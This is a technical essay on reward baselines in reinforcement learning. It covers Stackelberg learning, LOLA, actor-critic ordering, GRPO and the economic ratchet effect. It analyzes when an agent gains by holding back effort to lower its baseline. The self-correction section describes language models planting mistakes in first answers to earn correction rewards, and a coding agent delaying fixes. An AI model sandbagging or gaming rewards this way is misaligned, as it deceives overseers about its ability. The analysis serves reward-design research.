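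Comparisons within a batch need just as many outcomes, but they don't require waiting for the predictor to retrain. Training is therefore likely to respond to the partial derivative well before it responds to the predictor's reaction.

### Differentiating through the baseline's update

An agent that knows how the predictor learns can calculate the reaction instead of waiting for it. Fiez and colleagues derive the calculation for any pair of smooth costs, f₁ for the leader and f₂ for the follower. Writing D₁ and D₂ for derivatives with respect to the leader's and the follower's choices, the follower's reaction is

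Dr = −(D₂²f₂)⁻¹ D₂₁f₂,

and the leader descends the total derivative

Df₁ = D₁f₁ + D₂f₁ · Dr.

In the running example, f₁ = b − x + x²/2 and f₂ = (x − b)²/2. The curvature D₂²f₂ is 1 and the cross-derivative D₂₁f₂ is −1, so Dr = 1. The partial derivative of the agent's cost with respect to x is x − 1, and the cost rises one for one with b. The total derivative is therefore x − 1 + 1 = x, and gradient descent using it drives the agent's effort to zero.

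Fiez and colleagues prove that this rule converges to a local Stackelberg solution if the follower best-responds in every round. Their proof assumes that gradient estimates are correct on average, that the gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate, and that the follower's best response is well defined.

They also analyze a follower that learns by gradient steps while the leader's learning rate shrinks relative to the follower's. In zero-sum games, the pair still converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium under further stability assumptions, but in other games it may settle at a stable point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

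Their slow player leads because its update contains the reaction term. Its slowness keeps the follower near the follower's best response, which makes the formula for Dr accurate. Without the reaction term, the same slow player in the running example would end up at x = 1.

The agent has a reason to use the term if it can. Fiez and colleagues repeat the known result that, when the follower always has a single best response, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

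### Looking one step ahead

A related method anticipates only the other player's next learning step. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, called it LOLA. A LOLA learner asks how well it will do after its opponent has taken one gradient step of size η, and it adjusts its own behavior partly to influence that step. To its ordinary gradient it adds the term

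(effect of the opponent's choice on the learner's payoff) × (effect of the learner's choice on the opponent's gradient) × η.

In the running example, these effects are −1 and 1, so the added term is −η. The agent's incentive becomes 1 − x − η, and the agent settles at x = 1 − η. If each retraining is a single gradient step that closes a tenth of the gap, η is 0.1 and effort is 0.90. This matches the incentive-share calculation with n = 1, and it is much closer to the Nash point than to the Stackelberg point. Fiez and colleagues observe that, in general, LOLA's resting points need not be equilibria of either kind. They also show that replacing η with the inverse of the follower's curvature gives their own rule. In this example, that means setting η = 1.

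Even one step of anticipation can change behavior considerably. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of *naive learners*, which treat the opponent as fixed, averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. When a LOLA learner played a naive learner, the LOLA learner received −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than naive learners did against each other.

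LOLA assumes that the opponent is naive and that the learner knows the opponent's parameters or can estimate them. In a game where two players collect colored coins, LOLA learners took coins of their own color about 80 percent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but about 60 percent of the time when they had to estimate them.

*COLA* (2022) criticizes LOLA's assumption that the opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. This criticism is weaker for a baseline, because a predictor that minimizes squared error on recent outcomes is a naive learner.

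*COLA* also objects that LOLA can move players away from stable points. Several later methods try to correct these faults. One of them, described in *LOQA* (2024), combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees. However, an agent at x = 1 and b = 1 benefits from moving away from the stable point. The added term there is −η, and slightly less effort raises the agent's payoff once the baseline has followed.

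### When the whole environment responds

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning in an environment that changes with the learner's policy. A performatively stable policy is the best one for the environment it has produced, while a *performatively optimal* policy earns the highest return after the environment has responded to it. In the running example, full effort is stable for the agent and idleness is optimal.

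The ordinary policy gradient makes actions more likely if they lead to better-than-average results. Basu and colleagues add two terms to it:

- the effect of a policy change on which situations follow each action, weighted by how good the results are;
- the effect of a policy change on the reward for the same action in the same situation.

A retrained baseline affects the agent through the reward. In the running example, once the baseline responds fully, the second term is −1 and cancels the reward for effort.

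The proof requires rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the policy, and the learner must know or estimate how they change. Basu and colleagues describe the result as convergence to performatively optimal policies, but their theorems guarantee only that the learner's return comes within a certain distance of the optimum. In the class of environments they analyze most closely, and without the optional bonus for randomness, that distance includes a term of R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. Returns range from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ), so the theorem allows a shortfall of half the full range.

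The experiments are more persuasive than this bound. In a small grid world, the new method reached an average return of about 18 over 20 random seeds. A method that seeks stability hardly changed its policy, and its return stayed near 0. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which appeared two months earlier, pursues the same goal by trial and error.

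*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in a simulated lending market with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Approvals encourage further applications, and borrowers who repay become wealthier. A lender that pursued only profit earned about 7.5 million with the new method and 1.1 million with an ordinary policy gradient, averaged over 10 seeds.

Anticipation probably does not account for the whole difference. The ordinary learner ended up approving almost everyone, although even a lender that takes applicants' behavior as fixed should reject those likely to default. The two teams also share three members. Profits varied little between seeds in this comparison, but some of the inequality results had a standard deviation several times their mean.

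In the lending market, the learner is the lender, and the applicants respond to its decisions. A rewarded agent would correspond to the lender, and its baseline to the applicants. Neither paper tests this pairing, so the results show that a learner can benefit from differentiating through a response, but not that agents trained against a baseline do so.

### Planning against a known learning rule

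An agent can also plan all its actions in advance if it knows enough about how the other player learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a game with finitely many actions, repeated over T rounds. One player, the *optimizer*, knows that the other is a no-regret learner. Let V be the optimizer's payoff per round in the Stackelberg equilibrium that it leads.

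The optimizer can secure an average of almost V against any no-regret learner. In every round it plays its leader's strategy, slightly altered so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount. Because the learner's average regret goes to zero, the share of rounds in which it responds differently must also go to zero. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that for each action, no mixture of the others is always at least as good. The optimizer must know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

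Both players move in every round, so the optimizer does not need a slower schedule. It leads by repeating a strategy that it chose based on how the learner will eventually respond.

Whether the optimizer can get more than V depends on the game and the learner. Deng and colleagues prove that it cannot, apart from a vanishing amount per round, if

- the two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant;
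- the learner has only two actions;
- the learner has no *swap regret*, meaning that it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

But in some games the optimizer can do strictly better than V against a *mean-based* learner, which nearly always chooses an action whose record so far is close to the best. Several standard algorithms are mean-based. The optimizer gains by building up a misleading record and then exploiting the learner's slow adjustment to new behavior.

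Deng and colleagues express the best plan against such a learner as a control problem but leave open how to solve it efficiently. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) addresses that question with a hardness proof based on the Independent Set problem, which is often used to show that problems are computationally intractable.

The running example is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows a similar weakness. Suppose the baseline predicts the plain average of all past outcomes and the agent knows how long the run will last. Let u be the fraction of the run that has passed. An extra unit of outcome at u stays in the average for the rest of the run, and its weight shrinks as the record grows. In total, it lowers the agent's later rewards by −ln u. The net incentive for effort at that point is therefore

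1 + ln u.

This is negative until u = 1/e, or about 0.37, so the agent does nothing for the first 37 percent of the run. Its effort then rises gradually, to 0.31 at the halfway point and 1 at the end. Its average payoff, net of effort, is 1/2 − 1/e = 0.13 per round. An agent that holds its effort constant can get no more than 0 once the baseline has caught up, so planning earns more than the Stackelberg payoff. The average outcome is 0.37, compared with 0 for the idle leader and 1 for an agent that takes the prediction as fixed.

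The plan works because old outcomes never lose their influence on the baseline. If each retraining instead moves the baseline a fixed fraction α of the way toward the latest outcome, every reward equals the resulting rise in the baseline divided by α. Over a whole run, these rises add up to the final baseline minus the initial one. If outcomes are bounded, the agent's total reward therefore cannot exceed a fixed limit, and its average reward falls toward zero or below as the run gets longer. Effort still counts against the agent, so in the long run no plan does better than staying idle.

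## Baselines in the learning rule and baselines in the reward

In all the calculations so far, the agent earns y − b, so it benefits from a lower prediction. Most reinforcement-learning systems that use a baseline instead reward the agent with the plain outcome y and subtract b only when they work out how to change the policy. Even with the same predictor, retrained on the same results, the agent then gains nothing by lowering the predictions.

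### Why the baseline averages out

A policy gives each action a a probability π(a|s) in a situation s, and training adjusts the parameters behind those probabilities. In the simplest *policy-gradient* method, the agent tries an action and collects a reward R, and training then moves the parameters in proportion to

(R − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s).

The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, so the update raises the probability of actions that score above the baseline and lowers it for actions that score below.

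To see what b contributes on average, weight each action by its probability:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

= b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The second line works because the probabilities add up to 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give this argument in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* for any baseline that depends only on the situation. The baseline can be inaccurate, as long as it is the same for every action the agent could have taken.

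For example, a policy with a single parameter might choose with equal probability between two actions, with rewards of 11 and 10. The gradient of the log-probability is then ½ for the better action and −½ for the worse.

| Baseline | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | −5.00 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | −4.50 | 5.00 | 0.25 |

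A baseline of 10.5, the average reward, removes all the noise from the updates. If an agent pushed the baseline down to 0, it would still earn a reward of 10 or 11, and its updates would point in the same direction on average but be noisier.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tried something similar on language models whose answers score 0 or 1. It replaced the usual average with a constant baseline of either 0, so that the model learned only from correct answers, or 1, so that it learned only from wrong ones. Both versions reached about the same accuracy as the standard method, although earlier work had found an advantage in learning from wrong answers.

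Learning can proceed differently even when the average update is the same, because each update changes which actions the agent tries next. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that repeatedly picks one of a few options with fixed rewards. With the policy's own average reward as the baseline, eventually every update makes the best option more likely. Without a baseline, if any inferior option has a positive reward, the policy never stops making some updates that lower the probability of the best option. Both versions still converge to the best option. A baseline therefore does more to learning than reduce variance, but the point about incentives still holds.

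### The actor leads and the critic follows

*Actor-critic* learning trains the policy (the actor) together with a predictor of its future reward (the critic). The actor is the agent, and the critic does the work of the baseline predictor. After each step, a common version of the method computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's prediction, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The subtracted term V(s) is the baseline. The term γV(s′) stands in for later rewards and does depend on the action, which helps determine s′.

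The critic usually learns faster than the actor. Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, describe this as a Stackelberg game in which the actor leads and the critic follows. The actor changes the policy slowly and the critic reacts quickly, "so that the actor can factor in the critic's reaction in her update."

The leader in the running example stopped working because the baseline would catch up. The actor has no such reason to stop, because its reward doesn't contain the critic's prediction. If the agent in the running example earned y instead of y − b, its payoff would be x − x²/2 at every value of b. The partial and total derivatives would both be 1 − x, so the agent would choose x = 1 whether it led or followed. When the critic catches up, the actor only gets a better estimate of its own future reward.

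### Reversing the roles

Bhatnagar and colleagues also studied the opposite order, with a fast actor and a slow critic, which they call *critic-actor*. Each order corresponds to a different classical method for solving a decision problem.

*Policy iteration* computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats. Ordinary actor-critic learning approximates this procedure because the critic learns fast enough to evaluate the policy before it changes much.

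*Value iteration* never evaluates a policy in full. It replaces the value of each state with the best result that a single action can achieve, taking the current values of the next states as given. When the critic is slow, V hardly changes while the actor finds the best action for it. The critic then learns from those actions, so it moves the value of state i toward

min_a Σⱼ p(i, a, j) [g(i, a, j) + γV(j)],

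where p is the probability of reaching state j and g is the cost of the step. (Bhatnagar and colleagues minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards.) This is a small step of value iteration.

Both procedures stop only when V(i) equals this expression in every state. That condition is the Bellman equation, and its only solution is the values of an optimal policy. The order of play therefore affects how the values change during learning, but not where they end up. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that their critic-actor method comes as close to these values as desired if the cap on the actor's parameters is high enough. It cannot reach them exactly because the cap leaves every action with at least a small probability.

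The experiments compared the two orders in *grid worlds*, where an agent moves from cell to cell. Experiments 1 to 3 used the same three-dimensional grid with 1,000 cells and six possible moves, and each ran for 10⁸ steps with five random seeds. The value error is the Euclidean distance between the critic's values and the optimal ones.

| Experiment | Slower player | Power at which the critic's steps shrink | Value error | Average reward |
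|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actor | 0.55 | 79.3 | 91.6 |
| 1 | Critic | 1.00 | 17.6 | 92.2 |
| 2 | Actor | 0.75 | 41.3 | 91.7 |
| 2 | Critic | 0.75 | 41.5 | 92.2 |
| 3 | Actor | 0.55 | 80.9 | 91.7 |
| 3 | Critic | 0.95 | 21.9 | 91.7 |

The slow critic looks far more accurate in experiments 1 and 3, but the third column suggests that the order of play is not the cause. The critic's error falls steadily as its steps shrink faster, because a critic that keeps taking large steps keeps reacting to noise. In experiment 2, where both critics' steps shrink at the same rate, the errors are almost identical. The average reward hardly differs between the two orders in any of the three experiments, as expected if both lead to the same policy.

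In *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2024) extend the reversed order to agents that maximize long-run average reward and to critics that approximate values from a limited set of features. Such an agent may reach only a local optimum, shifted somewhat by the critic's approximation error. They prove that the critic's mean squared error falls below ε after roughly ε^−(2+δ) samples, for any small positive δ. They compare this with the ε^−2.5 that Wu and colleagues proved for ordinary actor-critic learning, although Wu and colleagues' main result concerns how close the actor comes to a stationary point.

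In three standard test environments, critic-actor had the best average reward of the six methods compared, by small margins. Its lead over ordinary actor-critic was larger than the standard errors only in a task where a car has to climb a hill. Training took about half as long in two of the environments, which is a more practical argument for the reversal than the higher rewards.

### The group mean, a baseline that never lags

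Many language models learn without a critic. In *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes G answers to the same prompt, and training uses their average reward as the baseline for each of them. Leaving aside a further division by the standard deviation, answer i gets the *advantage*

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G.

GRPO recomputes its baseline from the model's current answers at every batch, so the baseline is never out of date. If fast retraining alone made an agent perform below its ability, models trained with GRPO would perform far below theirs.

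The average does contain the answer's own reward, which breaks the condition that b must not depend on the action. To measure the damage, let m be the average reward of the other G − 1 answers. The group average is then Rᵢ/G + (1 − 1/G)m, and

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − Rᵢ/G − (1 − 1/G)m = (1 − 1/G)(Rᵢ − m).

The *leave-one-out* baseline m does not depend on answer i, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Including the answer's own reward in the baseline therefore only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/G, as Sakib (2026) proves in *Luck Is Not Skill*. With G = 8 answers, the factor is 0.875. A slightly larger training step can compensate for this, which is why *Le Critique* (2026) calls the bias "luckily not too problematic."

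The factor can matter when a penalty is applied outside the reward. Suppose the running example's agent learns from groups of eight attempts. If the penalty for effort is part of R, the factor shrinks the benefit and the penalty equally, and the agent settles at x = 1. If training applies the penalty separately, only the benefit shrinks, and the agent settles at x = 0.875. Language-model training also uses a penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from the original. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard form of GRPO applies this penalty outside the reward, whereas the usual leave-one-out method subtracts it from the reward. With groups of eight, applying the penalty outside the reward has the same effect as making it about 14 percent stronger.

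The factor shrinks every advantage and the standard deviation equally, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that the two baselines then give identical advantages. But Sakib warns that the proof of unbiasedness does not cover the divided advantages, because the standard deviation also depends on the answer's own reward.

A group mean can also separate a task's easiness d from the agent's effort x, which a predictor retrained on past results could not do. Answers to the same prompt share d but can differ in effort, so subtracting their average reward removes d and keeps the differences in effort that training needs.

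The baseline doesn't remove luck that affects only one answer in a group. Sakib calculates that if a grader wrongly fails 10 percent of correct answers, 57 percent of all-correct groups of eight will contain a false difference. He proposes giving all the answers in a group the same random faults. When tools were unreliable, this raised the final success rate of a small agent that used software tools by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three training runs. The experiment still missed the main criterion he had registered in advance, which concerned the whole learning curve.

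### When lowering the baseline pays

The *credit horizon* is the span of later rewards that training attributes to a given action. Suppose it covers H rewards after the current one. Training then credits an action at time t with

(yₜ − c·bₜ) + (yₜ₊₁ − c·bₜ₊₁) + … + (yₜ₊H − c·bₜ₊H),

where c is 1 if the baseline is part of the reward and 0 if it appears only in the learning rule. A weak result at time t can raise this sum through the baseline only if c is 1 and a retraining on that result lowers one of the predictions in the sum. The agent therefore gains from moving the baseline only if the baseline enters the summed reward *and* its reaction falls within the credit horizon.

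GRPO fails both parts of the condition. Better answers today raise the group average in the next batch, but training credits each answer only with its own reward. The placement of the baseline matters because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, however good the answers are, so a model whose reward was their total would have no reason to improve.

The average-reward method of Panda and Bhatnagar shows that the first part is not enough. It keeps a running average L of the agent's rewards, updated at every step, and defines the value of a situation as the sum of all later rewards, each minus L. L is therefore a baseline that follows the agent's own results. But the definition treats L as the same number whatever the agent does next, so an action gets no credit for lowering L, and the actor is still trained to raise its average reward.

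### Baselines that depend on the action

If the predictor also knows which action the agent chose, its prediction becomes b(s, a) and no longer averages out. What it subtracts from the average update is

Σₐ b(s, a) ∇π(a|s),

the gradient of the expected prediction with the predictor held fixed. Training then follows the gradient of R − b, just as if b were part of the reward, even though the designer subtracted it only in the learning rule.

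In the earlier example, where two actions earn rewards of 11 and 10, the predictor might expect 11 from the better action but only 9 from the worse one. The advantages are then 0 and 1, and the average update is −0.25, so training favors the worse action because the predictor underrates it. Retraining corrects the prediction for the worse action to 10. Both advantages become zero on average, and learning stops with the two actions still equally likely. The baseline has absorbed the whole difference between their rewards, much as it absorbs the idle leader's effort in the running example.

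The condition therefore has to apply to what the average update maximizes, and where b appears in the designer's formula can be misleading. GRPO is a mild case, because the baseline for each reward includes 1/G of that same reward.

A designer can remove the bias by adding back the missing gradient. This may not be worth doing, since Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tucker and others in which learned baselines of this kind reduced variance no further than baselines that ignored the action. A predictor can also use extra information without introducing bias. For language models, *Le Critique* gives a sufficient condition, which is that the extra information is independent of the next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far.

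### Critics that lag

An outdated critic subtracts an inaccurate baseline, but the average update stays correct because the baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes. The agent therefore has no incentive to keep the critic outdated.

However, if γV(s′), the critic's estimate of later rewards, is still too high for some situations, the actor will learn to seek them out until the critic catches up. The critic is then wrong about where reward lies, and the agent earns nothing by exploiting the error. The slow critics of Bhatnagar and colleagues lagged throughout training, but the actors trained with them did as well as the others.

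Wrong baselines can still slow learning badly. Liu and colleagues describe a policy that trains in an easy and a hard environment with one critic that can't distinguish between them. In one of their examples, three options earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in the easy environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. A policy that picks each option equally often averages 0.9 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, so the shared critic predicts 0.55. Every reward in the easy environment is above that prediction and every reward in the hard one is below it, so training reinforces even the worst option in the easy environment and discourages even the best option in the hard one.

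The critic's errors cancel on average, and the policy still ends up at the best option, but they can slow learning, which matters when training time is limited. In a simulated walking task, giving the critic information about which environment it was in raised the average return on new terrain from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and to 190.4 with another. A lagging critic produces the same kind of error over time, so a designer has a good reason to keep it up to date, but this reason differs from the one that applies when the baseline is part of the reward.

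### Planting mistakes in order to correct them

A student whose grade depends on the improvement between two drafts has a reason to put mistakes in the first. Language models can face the same incentive when training rewards them for correcting their own answers. Let r₁ be 1 if the model's first attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define r₂ the same way for its second attempt. With a reward of r₂ − r₁, the model writes both the second attempt and the first attempt that serves as its baseline.

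Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that a model might deliberately degrade its first answer under this reward. For two attempts, they instead use 0.5r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) and apply the total to both attempts. This total is still higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one (1) than for two right answers (0.5).

They nevertheless report that training improved the first answers, probably because small models hardly revise. Before training, 93 percent of one such model's wrong second answers were almost copies of its first answers. If r₂ always equals r₁, the reward is 0.5r₁, so a better first answer increases the reward. The model would have an incentive to plant mistakes only as it became good at correcting them.

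SCoRe, an earlier method for teaching self-correction, shows how much depends on the credit horizon. It adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second attempt. If training also credits the first attempt with a fraction γ of the second attempt's reward, the first attempt receives

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)].

If the model can get the second attempt right either way, getting the first attempt right adds 1 − γα to the return. Deliberately getting the first attempt wrong therefore earns a higher return whenever γα is above 1.

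| Reward credited to the first attempt | Right twice | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|
| r₂ − r₁ | 0 | 1 |
| The formula of Cho and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 |
| SCoRe, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SCoRe, γ = 0.8 and α = 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| SCoRe, γ = 0.8 and α = 10 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced SCoRe, set γ to 0 in its main experiments. The horizon then ends with each attempt, so the bonus cannot reward a bad first answer, however large α is. The paper also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1 and found that the model failed to learn to correct itself. It did not test the combination in the last row, where, by the arithmetic, planting mistakes earns much more reward.

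Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing this exploit in their own codebase. In their method, a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges the argument and then answers again. Training treats both answers as one sequence, so the first answer gets credit when the second succeeds.

The reward formula removes the gain from planting a mistake by also rewarding a correct first answer. A model that is right throughout earns 1 for each of its two answers and 0.4 for a correct ruling, or 2.4 in total. If its first answer is wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 when the opposing argument was also wrong and 1 otherwise. With the 0.4 for a correct ruling, the total is at most 2.4, so planting a mistake never earns more than being right throughout.

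Averaged over nine benchmarks, the accuracy of first answers rose during training from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for one model and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for another. Abbasloo and Cheng treat this as a safety check and do not attribute the improvement to their method, since first answers also improved under the other training methods they compared.

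## How a patient agent holds back when the baseline follows

An agent whose reward is y − b can benefit from a weak result if retraining then lowers a prediction within the agent's credit horizon. The agent loses some reward now and gains a little on each later step. Whether this is a net gain depends on how much weight training gives to later rewards and how quickly the baseline adjusts to a new result.

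### The incentive share

Suppose the designer updates the baseline after every step by the rule

b ← (1 − α)b + αy,

where α is the fraction of the gap between the prediction and the latest outcome that one update closes. The agent has a discount factor γ, so a reward k steps later counts γᵏ times as much as a reward today. (This calculation and the others in this section that use the running example are illustrations and come from no paper.)

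Now raise the outcome of one step by one unit and leave everything else the agent does unchanged.

1. The reward for that step rises by 1.
2. The next prediction rises by α, which costs the agent γα.
3. The prediction after that is higher by α(1 − α), because the update keeps only 1 − α of the old prediction. This costs γ²α(1 − α).
4. Each further cost is γ(1 − α) times the one before.

The costs add up to γα/(1 − γ + γα), and subtracting them from 1 gives

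incentive share = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γα).

For example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the losses are 0.090, 0.073, 0.059 and so on. They total 0.47, so the agent keeps 0.53 of the extra unit. The earlier version of the incentive share included only one payoff after n retrainings, whereas this one includes the immediate reward and all the later ones.

| Incentive share | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
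| γ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the running example, one more unit of effort reduces the agent's payoff by x, so each number in the table is also the effort the agent chooses. It chooses the same effort at every step, however high the prediction b has climbed, because b does not appear in the formula.

The table is easier to read with two lengths of time in mind. The agent's horizon, H = γ/(1 − γ), is the combined weight of all later rewards when today's reward has a weight of 1. It is 9 steps for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. The baseline's memory, M = 1/α, is roughly the number of recent outcomes that shape the prediction. In these terms,

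incentive share = M/(M + H).

The agent keeps half of an extra unit when its horizon is as long as the baseline's memory. An agent with γ = 0.99 is patient by most standards, yet it works at half effort against a baseline with a memory of 100 steps. Against a baseline that repeats the last outcome, its effort is 0.01.

The two solutions of the original game lie at the ends of this scale. If γ is 0, the agent keeps everything and works at x = 1, as in the Nash equilibrium. As γ approaches 1, the share falls toward 0, the Stackelberg solution in which the agent is idle.

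If credit stops at the end of an episode and the designer retrains only between episodes, the share is 1 for any γ. The share also rises toward 1 as a run nears its end. For an agent that counts all remaining rewards equally, the share with n steps left is (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, this is 0.35 ten steps before the end and 1 at the last step, so an agent that can tell when the run will end works harder as the end approaches.

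The incentive to hold back is also weaker on rare tasks. Suppose the predictor keeps a separate estimate for each kind of task, and one kind comes up on average once in 20 steps. A good result on that task raises only the predictions for later tasks of the same kind, so the agent's horizon covers a twentieth as many affected predictions. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the share is then 0.67 instead of 0.09. The effect of rarity is smaller if the predictor generalizes across tasks, because a good result on one task then raises the predictions for others.

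### What an accurate baseline costs

A designer could restore most of the agent's effort by choosing a very small α, but the baseline would then also adjust slowly when the tasks change.

Suppose the outcome is y = d + x + noise, and the easiness d changes at random from step to step, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the noise's. If q is the variance of these changes, the predictor's mean squared error at constant effort settles at

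σ² + (α²σ² + q)/(α(2 − α)).

The term α²σ² comes from noise that shifts the baseline as if difficulty had changed, and q comes from real changes in difficulty that the baseline does not yet reflect. Setting q = σ²/90 gives the following results for an agent with γ = 0.99.

| α | Mean squared error | Agent's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.56σ² | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.11σ² | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.01σ² | 0.01 |

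For this rate of change, α = 0.1 is the most accurate setting, so a designer who tunes the retraining only for accuracy would choose it and get 9 percent of full effort from the agent. Choosing α = 0.01 instead raises the error by about 40 percent and makes the agent work more than five times as hard, but the predictor's loss gives the designer no reason to choose it.

### The ratchet effect

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*. According to V. Bhaskar's paper *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, it was prominent in early discussions of Soviet planning. A factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one for the following years, so its manager had less reason to produce. It also arises in capitalist firms, and Bhaskar cites workplace studies from 1931, 1952 and 1979 that documented workers restricting their output.

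Weitzman called the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning." In his model, an enterprise optimizes over many periods, its results are partly random, and an explicit rule determines how its performance affects later targets.

The running example has the same basic structure, and the enterprise's patience can be expressed as an interest rate. If the enterprise discounts at a rate r per period, then γ = 1/(1 + r), and the incentive share becomes r/(r + α). An enterprise that discounts at 10 percent a year, under a planner who closes half of the gap each year, would keep a sixth of any extra output. The result would be different under five-year plans that fixed targets for the whole period instead of moving them every year.

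Laffont and Tirole (1988) list Weitzman's paper among those that study the ratchet effect with "nonoptimal mechanisms", meaning incentive schemes that are not the best the planner could have chosen. This is a limitation in a theory of planning, because the planner might be expected to recognize a deliberately bad year. It matters less here, because a baseline predictor follows a fixed rule that does not account for why an outcome was low.

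A two-period model shows the effect in its simplest form. *Incentive Mechanism Design Aiming at Deflated Performance Manipulation in Retail Firms* (Luo, Wang and Li, 2016) considers a store manager whose bonus is proportional to the amount by which her sales exceed a target. Headquarters sets the second-year target at h times the first-year sales, and the manager discounts the second year by δ. Leaving aside her reputation, her first-year effort is 1 − hδ times her second-year effort, when her sales no longer affect a later target.

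This factor is the incentive share with the sum cut off after one later reward, where h corresponds to α and δ to γ. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, she keeps 0.55 of the bonus for extra sales. An agent that faced the same adjustment indefinitely would keep only 0.18, so a two-period model can greatly understate the ratchet effect in a long relationship.

Reputation counteracts the incentive to hold back. In the model, good first-year sales also raise headquarters' opinion of the manager's talent, and hence her fixed wage in the second year. If this effect is strong enough, she works harder in the first year than in the second. An agent whose only payoff is y − b gets no such offsetting gain from a good result.

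Luo and colleagues were mainly interested in a subtler response than working less, in which the manager makes the sales but reports some of them a year late. They say shrewd managers often prefer this. For each unit she delays, she loses a bonus this year, earns it next year, and lowers next year's target by h. Without reputation or punishment, the delay is profitable whenever δ(1 + h) is above 1, and the values above give 1.35.

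An agent that can choose when its results enter the record has the same option. A coding agent might fix a bug before the designer retrains the baseline but wait until afterward to submit the fix. Its effort would then look normal over a long period, even though each retraining used results that were too low.

### When both sides are learning how hard the job is

In the models so far, the target follows a fixed rule. Bhaskar asked what happens when the employer is fully rational, draws the correct conclusions from each result, and chooses the best contract every period. His answer is that the problem can get worse. The result depends on several assumptions:

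- The employer and the worker start with the same uncertainty about whether the job is easy or hard.
- The employer sees the output but not the effort, and a result that suggests high effort also suggests an easy job.
- The employer can commit to a contract for only one period at a time.
- The worker is risk-averse and earns no more than he could get elsewhere.
- What he could get elsewhere does not depend on how hard this job turns out to be.

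The worker gains from shirking because he knows something about the result that the employer doesn't. In one of Bhaskar's examples, with numbers chosen here for illustration, a worker who makes an effort succeeds with probability 0.8 if the job is easy and 0.6 if it is hard. If he shirks, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both sides initially think the job is equally likely to be easy or hard. The employer expects effort, but the worker shirks.

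| Probability that the job is easy | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Employer, who assumes effort | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Worker, who knows he shirked | 0.60 | 0.40 |

After either result, the employer thinks the job is harder than the worker does. She therefore offers a contract that would just compensate someone for a harder job, and the worker makes a profit on it. Bhaskar shows that the worker can gain even if he is not more optimistic than the employer after every result. Under Bhaskar's assumptions, at least one result always leaves the worker more optimistic, and he can turn down the next contract when it looks unattractive.

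The employer can respond by paying more for good results today, so that the worker loses more by shirking than he gains later. But this creates a second problem if effort can take any value in a range. Suppose the employer wants an effort of 0.6 and has raised the reward for output enough to prevent shirking. The worker can now make an extra profit today by choosing 0.7, and he loses nothing tomorrow because he can always leave if the employer expects too much, so he won't stop at 0.6. Bhaskar concludes that no contract can produce a first-period effort strictly between the lowest and highest levels.

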